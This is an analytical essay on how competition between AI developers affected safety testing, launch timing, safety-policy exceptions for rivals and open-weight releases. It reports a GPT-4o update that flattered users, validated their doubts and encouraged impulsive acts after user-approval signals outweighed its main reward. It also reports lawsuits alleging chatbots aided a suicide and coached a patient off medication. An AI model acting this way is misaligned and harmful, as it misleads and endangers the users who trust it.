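| It had planned months of evaluation | The complaint cites "reports", but the Post article gives no planned length |
| Altman moved the launch forward from later in the year to beat Google | Allegation. The two dates fit it |
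| Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time | Allegation. The Post reported complaints from employees, but not that he overruled them |
| The hurry contributed to Adam's death | Allegation, which a court would have to decide |

Other plaintiffs have repeated the claim. In a press release about suits filed in November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project said that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a single week to beat Google's Gemini. The same organisation helps to represent the Raines, so its statement is not independent evidence.

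The link between the hurried week of testing and the death is the weakest part of the argument. The preparedness team was testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a second week of that work would probably not have shown how the model behaved towards a distressed teenager over several months. The family's lawyers have a better point about the kind of testing OpenAI did, based on figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. When testers asked GPT-4o one harmful question at a time, it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of cases, but in conversations with several turns its score fell to 73.5%. More time spent on single questions would have produced the same score. Haste may explain why OpenAI did not run the harder test before the launch, but it had another eleven months to run it before Adam died.

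OpenAI argued in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In a public post, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. The post does not mention the launch date.

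The Raines may not need to prove why OpenAI launched when it did. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) explains that they also claim the chatbot had a defective design and lacked proper warnings. Those claims rely on California's strict liability law, under which a product is judged by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits. OpenAI's motive matters more to the family's demand for punitive damages, for which they allege that the company consciously disregarded the safety of young users.

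The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve California suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Plaintiffs are still filing new suits. In October 2026, the parents of an Amazon engineer with epilepsy sued, alleging that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, the day after she died.

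According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also say that it went from one release to the next without enough testing, and that it used flattery and imitation of human feeling to keep people using the product. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits, so the claims about Google and about Altman overruling staff remain allegations.

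### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time much further. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

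The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change, because testing took up only part of those six months, while the few days for o3 were how long some testers had. Eight sources are still a lot for a story of this kind, and they agreed on the direction of the change, but each may have seen only part of the process. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people inside OpenAI, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

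OpenAI responded that automated tests had sped up its evaluations. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. By then, the framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them.

The answer is partly reasonable. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for every new version, so a developer can test more in a week than it could in 2023. But an automated test measures only what somebody thought of in advance. GPT-4o's scores on self-harm, for example, depended on whether the test used one question or a whole conversation. Automation also saves little time after the test is run, when someone has to interpret a worrying score, retrain the model and check that the repair worked. The newspaper's sources said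 that OpenAI was spending less time and money on both finding and reducing the risks.

The evidence that competition shortened o3's testing is fairly good, though it comes from anonymous sources. Whether the standard of testing fell depends on how much of the earlier six months' work can now be automated, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle this. Within two weeks of the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update with a fault that its automated tests had missed.

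### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. A model's habit of telling people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

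The fault came from the way OpenAI teaches a model how to behave after its initial training. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model generate many responses, scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

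A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users score them 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 8 − 2*w* and the flattering one 6 + 3*w*. The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.4, so it wins by 7.3 to 7.05 at 0.35 but loses by 7.1 to 7.35 at 0.45. Because training favours the higher-scoring answer, a small change in *w* can reverse the model's behaviour.

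OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report on how the company trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers therefore kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. These warnings are the best evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, though they reached the public only through unnamed sources.

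OpenAI's checks before launching the April update included automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version liked it. But the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn that kind of approval. A good result was almost guaranteed, so it gave little independent reason to think the model was better.

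Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the checks required for a new version did not include a test for it. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against experienced testers' vague unease, and they relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

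By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that lasted four or five days reached many of them. Defenders of early release can fairly point out that public use exposed within a weekend a fault that the company had missed.

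OpenAI's quick return to the old version is only weak evidence that it put safety ahead of revenue. The rollback kept ChatGPT running and cost few if any sales, and a chatbot that irritates people is also bad for business. The changes OpenAI made afterwards could cost more. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It added evaluations for sycophancy, planned an early test phase for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to its experts' impressions.

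In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure than a quick click on a button. But a company that sells subscriptions wants long-term satisfaction anyway, and someone may be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with their delusion.

OpenAI's account of this episode shows that it gave users' approval more weight than expert judgement. The launch date seems to have played no part, because no outside event set a deadline. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged flattery, but the company did not exactly lower a safety standard, because it had never made flattery a reason to stop a launch. Approval matters commercially because people who like a chatbot come back to it, but a developer with no interest in money might also have trusted its users. The company may well have made the mistake sincerely,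 but a business that depends on being liked will find it easy to repeat.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat OpenAI's best models on several tests. On 1 December Altman, who wanted staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, sent them a memo declaring a "code red". Goldman (2025) noted that Google's managers had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier.

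Altman asked staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The agents included one for shopping, and SAN's *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT as Google’s Gemini surges* reports that OpenAI also put off Pulse, a personal assistant. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, were to stop for eight weeks.

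OpenAI gave up or postponed income by delaying advertising, in order to protect its number of users, which SAN put at 800 million a week, against 650 million a month for Google's Gemini. This looks more like a response to competitive pressure than an attempt to increase sales that winter. Over a longer period the two are hard to separate, since OpenAI expected to need $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable and could not earn that without the users. The code red was also less unusual than it sounded. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared one before whenever it wanted everyone to work on one goal.

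OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that customers such as Zoom and Shopify had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman declared the code red.

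*OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, a report carried by the news aggregator Briefly, cited unnamed sources who said that pressure from competitors had led OpenAI to move the launch from later in December to about 9 December. Simo's evidence does not rule this out, because a model can be ready for weeks and still come out early because of a rival. The report was also nearly right about a date that OpenAI had not announced, which suggests that its sources knew the plans. Competition probably moved the launch forward by between a few days and three weeks.

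Reports that some staff wanted more time before the launch are less well sourced. They depend on unnamed people, and no known document or named employee supports them. It is also unclear what the extra time was for. Engineers often want another week to make a model more capable, and such a request would not be evidence of a safety concern. Kahn's article on the day of the launch mentions no such disagreement. The customers' trial does not answer the question either, because those companies were testing how well the model worked for them.

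There is fair evidence that OpenAI chose GPT-5.2's launch date for commercial reasons, but no strong evidence that it dropped a safety test to meet that date. The more worrying part of the code red was how OpenAI would judge its models. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, seven months after such signals had helped to produce the flattering update. Futurism concluded that OpenAI was prepared to accept more flattery in return for more use, but "better use" could also mean using the signals more carefully. Simo said that GPT-5.2 had improved on tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In April, OpenAI had been researching emotional reliance but not checking for it before launches.

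## Safety policies that make exceptions for competitors, 2025–2026

In 2024 and 2025 competition affected when OpenAI launched models and how long its staff had to test them. OpenAI and Anthropic also began to account for rivals in their safety policies, the published rules on which safeguards a model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival behaved recklessly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it could not make a model safe enough. Both companies argued that one careful developer cannot keep the world safe alone. That may be right, but a company that only wanted to keep selling its models would make the same argument.

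### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it would open new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

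If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for doing so.

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
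- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

The reasoning is that if a rival's unguarded model will already help someone build a weapon, OpenAI's refusals protect people less than they did.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a terrible attack from 1% to 3%, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 3.2%. OpenAI could fairly call that a small change. But if four more developers reason the same way and each adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance reaches 4%, although none of the five thinks it has increased the risk by much.

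The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but it sets OpenAI's minimum by the rival's safeguards rather than by the danger. If the rival has none, the condition allows OpenAI to keep very few. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is probably the strongest of the four conditions, because it would invite questions from regulators and customers.

OpenAI can also take its rivals' weak safeguards into account without using the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendation. A commentary on LessWrong's mirror site, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it leaves largely open how much assurance OpenAI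 needs.

OpenAI is not known to have used the exception. In August 2026 it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but none was known to have appeared by early December.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The promise always had exceptions, though many people took it as unconditional. Williams and Freund trace these exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, six months before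 OpenAI adopted a competitor clause, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters against help with biological weapons. It moved the stronger measures that future models would need, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Appendix A sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations.

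| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
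| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that situation. Such a race is likely, since Amodei estimates that leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*).

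If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model mainly because its rivals are no safer, it must explain how it compared itself with them, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements, like OpenAI's duty to acknowledge a change, make the exception harder to use quietly.

The timing of the new policy gives its critics some support. Under the old one, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, which AI reaches only if it doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had complained that the old threshold required subjective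 judgements, which is a fair reason to change it, but it made the change when its models were close to reaching it.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which places no burden on the company because any company has that freedom. It also gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it redefined its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The later text retained the commitments about competitors.

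Appendix A may soon matter in practice. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported in the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, that that model had not met it. The judgement was close even for past models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold was 2. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications. If it is about to build a "highly capable" model, its promise to delay depends on whether it judges that it has a clear lead.

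### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone can be set out in four steps.

1. If one company pauses, its rivals carry on.
2. The least careful developers then set the pace.
3. The company that paused falls behind, and loses its influence over safety.
4. A lone pause can therefore leave the world less safe than no pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises made alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

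Rivals would not stop completely if one developer held back a model, but they might slow down, because developers have repeatedly hurried in response to one another, as OpenAI and Google did in 2022 and 2023. A leader that holds a model back removes a reason for others to hurry and denies them a model to copy. OpenAI's own forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 would slow the race. A company in third place has much less of this effect, so the argument that rivals would carry on regardless is stronger for followers than for leaders.

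A pause can also speed rivals up if customers switch to them, because they can spend the extra money on computing power. But according to Williams and Freund, a real pause would be a credible sign that a company took the danger seriously and might push governments to act. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, since no leading developer has tried a long pause.

The claim that the least careful developers would set the pace holds only if they are also among the most capable. When the leader stops, the next most capable developer sets the pace, and it may be fairly careful too. Worry is most justified where one unguarded model is enough to do the damage. But in that case a careful company does little to reduce the danger by continuing, unless its work produces defences that others can use.

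The step about influence is the weakest. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that a company can still encourage good practice when it is not the leader, though less powerfully. Anthropic's history supports this. It published its first safety policy in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead of it. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. A company would surely lose the ability to study the most dangerous models if it fell years behind, but not if it fell a few weeks behind.

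The conclusion therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and who else is in the race. Suppose the careful company's model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models together add 1 point. Pausing removes the 0.2 points, so it makes the world less safe only if it increases the rivals' contribution by more than a fifth. A one-month pause is unlikely to do that, but a pause of a year or more could, if customers and engineers move to less careful companies.

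Anthropic's argument supports an exception for long pauses in a close race with a reckless rival, but it does not justify dropping the commitment to shorter delays. Anthropic itself unilaterally delayed its next model for at least six weeks in November 2026. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But by his estimate, Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind, so a short American delay would not put them ahead.

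### A model of a race to build AI

Economists and philosophers studied this problem before any company wrote a competitor clause. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, determined by luck, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

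Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level more than *d* below it. Winning that way gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − *d*, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can raise *s* without losing until these payoffs are equal, at *s* = *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

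The number of teams matters too. The figures below are the model's results when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities, even its own | Average chance if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race closer, and teams in a closer race take fewer safety precautions. When teams know about capabilities, the risk also rises on average. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety level to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing about capabilities choose the same moderate level in every case. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety in deciding the winner. The weak teams are then the reckless ones, and added competition makes them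 less likely to win.

The model gives some support to Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead, because a large lead lets a team in the model be careful. It also gives a reason to doubt how often the promise will apply, since a crowded race rarely has a clear leader. But the model makes strong assumptions: there is only one race, with one winner, the teams hold no talks, and safety work never makes a product better. Real developers release new AI models every few months, so a company that loses one round can win the next.

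### When waiting fails and a shared rule works

A simpler example separates competition from indifference. Two companies have each finished a model and can release it now or wait a month to complete the safety tests. If they release at the same time, each earns $3 billion. If only one releases now, it earns $5 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Every untested release also does harm that costs each company $1 billion, through lawsuits, lost trust or its own concern for the public. Both companies bear this cost because the public blames the whole industry. The table shows each company's earnings minus these costs, in billions of dollars.

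| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases now | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each earn $1 billion more by releasing now than by waiting, whatever the other does. So both release and earn $1 billion each, when they could have earned $3 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

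An early release always brings a company an extra $2 billion in sales. If the harm from its own release costs it more than that, it will wait even when its rival doesn't, and no rule is necessary. If the harm costs it less than $2 billion, it has no reason to wait alone, though both companies would be better off if both waited. If the harm costs $1 billion, a fine of more than $1 billion for releasing untested models makes waiting the better choice for each company. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine must be more than $2 billion.

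Even without a regulator, companies might wait to release their models if they face the same choice with every new one. Suppose each company waits until the other releases a model early, then releases early every time after that. The first company to release early gains $1 billion once and loses $2 billion in every later round. Waiting is more profitable as long as the company values a dollar in the next round at more than a third of a dollar today.

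Such a truce depends on where the companies start. If both begin with strict safeguards and relax them only when the other cheats, they will stay strict. If both begin with weaker safeguards and tighten them only on strong evidence that every rival has already done so, neither will ever tighten first. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it, and now begins lower and promises to raise it if they do. OpenAI's clause has its faults, but it still begins with the stricter safeguards, so in this respect OpenAI's 2025 policy is better designed for cooperation than Anthropic's 2026 one.

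*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then working with OpenAI, argues that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, share the gains from cooperation and the losses from a race, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. In the example, a company that waits alone ends up $1 billion worse off than if it had joined the race, and one that breaks a truce ends up $1 billion better off. Shrinking either amount makes cooperation easier. The paper recommends joint research, more outside oversight, and correcting false beliefs about how hard rivals are racing. OpenAI held such a belief in November 2022, when it was mistaken about Anthropic's plans.

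A shared rule between companies is not enough if neither bears the harm. If harm cost the two companies in the example nothing, they would have no reason to agree to wait, although the public would suffer just as much. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast businesses should adopt a powerful new technology when society learns about its dangers only with time. They found that gradual adoption is best for society, and that firms adopt too fast when they do not pay for all the damage. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Their model concerns the use of a technology across an economy, so it applies only loosely to a single company's launch date. But it shows that the profit motive can bring a release forward even without a race.

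### Rushed work in structural biology

There is little good evidence on whether racing makes AI less safe, because researchers have no agreed measure of a model's safety. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, do have agreed measures of quality, and they also race, because journals give most of the credit to whoever publishes first.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank to study competition between scientists. This public archive records when scientists worked on a protein's structure and how accurate their results are. Hill and Stein used facts known beforehand to estimate how much attention each protein's structure was likely to attract. They found that the more promising proteins drew more competing teams, and that scientists finished these structures faster and to a lower standard.

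Promising proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large consortia whose job was to determine many structures. These scientists had less to gain from publishing first, and the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in their work. This is good evidence that the race caused much of the decline.

*Scooped!*, a companion study by the same researchers, compared the winners and losers of such races. The losing teams were about 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal and received about a fifth fewer citations. Scientists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected losing to do more harm than it did.

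The comparison with AI has limits. A poor protein structure can mislead other researchers, but somebody can improve it later, while the damage from an unsafe model may be permanent. AI developers also have more money at stake and can lose customers as well as credit. The finding that the fear of coming second is exaggerated probably still applies to AI. Anthropic's revenue, for example, kept growing in the third quarter of 2026 although its models had arguably fallen behind OpenAI's. A company that overestimates how much it would lose by coming second will cut more corners on safety than even its own interest justifies.

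### A rule or a preference

Critics of the new policies say that a company has hardly made a promise if it will keep its safeguards only while its rivals do. They see such a commitment as a preference that the company will act on when the sacrifice is acceptable. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic replaced the one line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it, and notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the original promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that nothing in the policy can now stop the release of a finished model, and that Anthropic commits itself to safety only when it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again".

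Critics can also say that a company interested only in profit would have written much the same policy. A delay is very expensive for Anthropic only if customers leave for a rival, which is least likely when no rival has an equally good model or when rivals are delaying too. Appendix A requires Anthropic to wait in roughly these situations, and Anthropic made no such promise for situations in which waiting is expensive.

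This is a serious point, but it does not prove bad faith. Waiting is also most useful when a company has a clear lead, because no careless rival can take its place. A company that cared only about safety, and believed the argument against pausing alone, would promise to wait in the same cases. The text of the policy is therefore poor evidence of motive, and Anthropic's conduct in a close race, when it has no obligation to wait, is better evidence.

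The main defence of the change is that it is more honest. Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about it, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the old exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also accepted that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since admitting it would do the company serious harm. Consistent with this, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop.

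But a promise can be useful even if the company would probably break it. Breaking it in public would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and alerted governments, and fear of that might have made the company more careful beforehand. Williams and Freund concede that a report that admits high risk but defends the release will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it. Anthropic's new safety goals are not binding, and the company mostly judges its own progress towards them.

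Critics press Anthropic hardest on regulation. They argue that if no company can be careful alone without falling behind, Anthropic should be working very hard for a law that binds everyone, and that its efforts fell short of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since asked for common rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would let regulators block a model's release or even its training. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted developers to prove their safeguards work at each new level of ability, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground.

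In the two-company example, both companies should want such a rule, whether they care about safety or only about money. Until the details are set, a company therefore gives up little by supporting one. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass it. A company that proposed a limit its own next model would fail would be making a real sacrifice.

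## Open-weight releases: Llama, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a developer keeping control of a model after releasing it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and most of the fees it could charge for using the model. Meta did this for years with its Llama models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did it that August with two models called gpt-oss. Giving away work worth millions of dollars may still be consistent with a profit motive, depending on what else the company sells.

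### How a free model can pay

Once people can download a good model, any cloud company can run it for customers, so the price of using it falls towards the cost of renting the chips. Companies selling slightly better models then have to charge less too. Altman made a similar argument in October 2022, when he told OpenAI's board that giving a model away would make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

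Free models also attract developers, who build tools for them and get used to working with them. They help with hiring, because many researchers want outsiders to use their work. They can support a company's other businesses too. A chipmaker or cloud provider earns more when people use more AI, whoever made it, and an advertising company can put cheap AI into the products that carry its ads.

Publishing a model is profitable when it brings its developer more money through other businesses than it costs in lost sales. In 2024 Meta sold no access to its models, so it had no such sales to lose and almost any benefit was enough. If publishing Claude had cost Anthropic half of its 2025 revenue, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion, and Anthropic had no other business that could make up for it.

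*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares open weights with the free software of the 1990s. Microsoft was openly hostile to free software at first but later supported the free operating system Linux on its own cloud. Oracle, which sells a database, bought the developer of a free one. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, concludes that a company that controls distribution, infrastructure or the customer relationship gains when adjacent products become cheap.

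### How Meta's policy changed

Meta, which makes its money from advertising, released the first Llama in February 2023. When it released Llama 2 in July, it gave safety as a reason, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that outside developers would test the models and solve problems quickly "as a community". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

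In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said, "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research," unlike for closed developers (Fortune, 2025). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Meta also told developers they could run Llama 3.1 on their own machines for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, and acknowledged that a widely used model was good for Meta too. Zuckerberg's reasoning would stop applying once Meta had model revenue to lose.

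| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to April 2025 | Llama, versions 1 to 4 | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed; used in Meta's own products and by a few partners |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed; Meta sells access through an API |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a family of models for laptops | Open weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |

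By July 2025 Zuckerberg was hedging about whether Meta would openly release its most powerful models, citing the risks. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that he was moving the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, said the open approach had lost support inside Meta after Llama 4 performed poorly.

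Muse Spark, the model that replaced Llama, came out in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as "purpose-built for Meta's products". Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold, since outsiders could not pay for access. In July Meta began charging businesses for a new version, which it had never done with a model before. Zuckerberg said the price was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Quartz (2026) reported that he was under pressure from Wall Street over Meta's spending on infrastructure. *Meta Sparks A Price War* explains that Meta could afford such prices because it can subsidise its models with advertising revenue.

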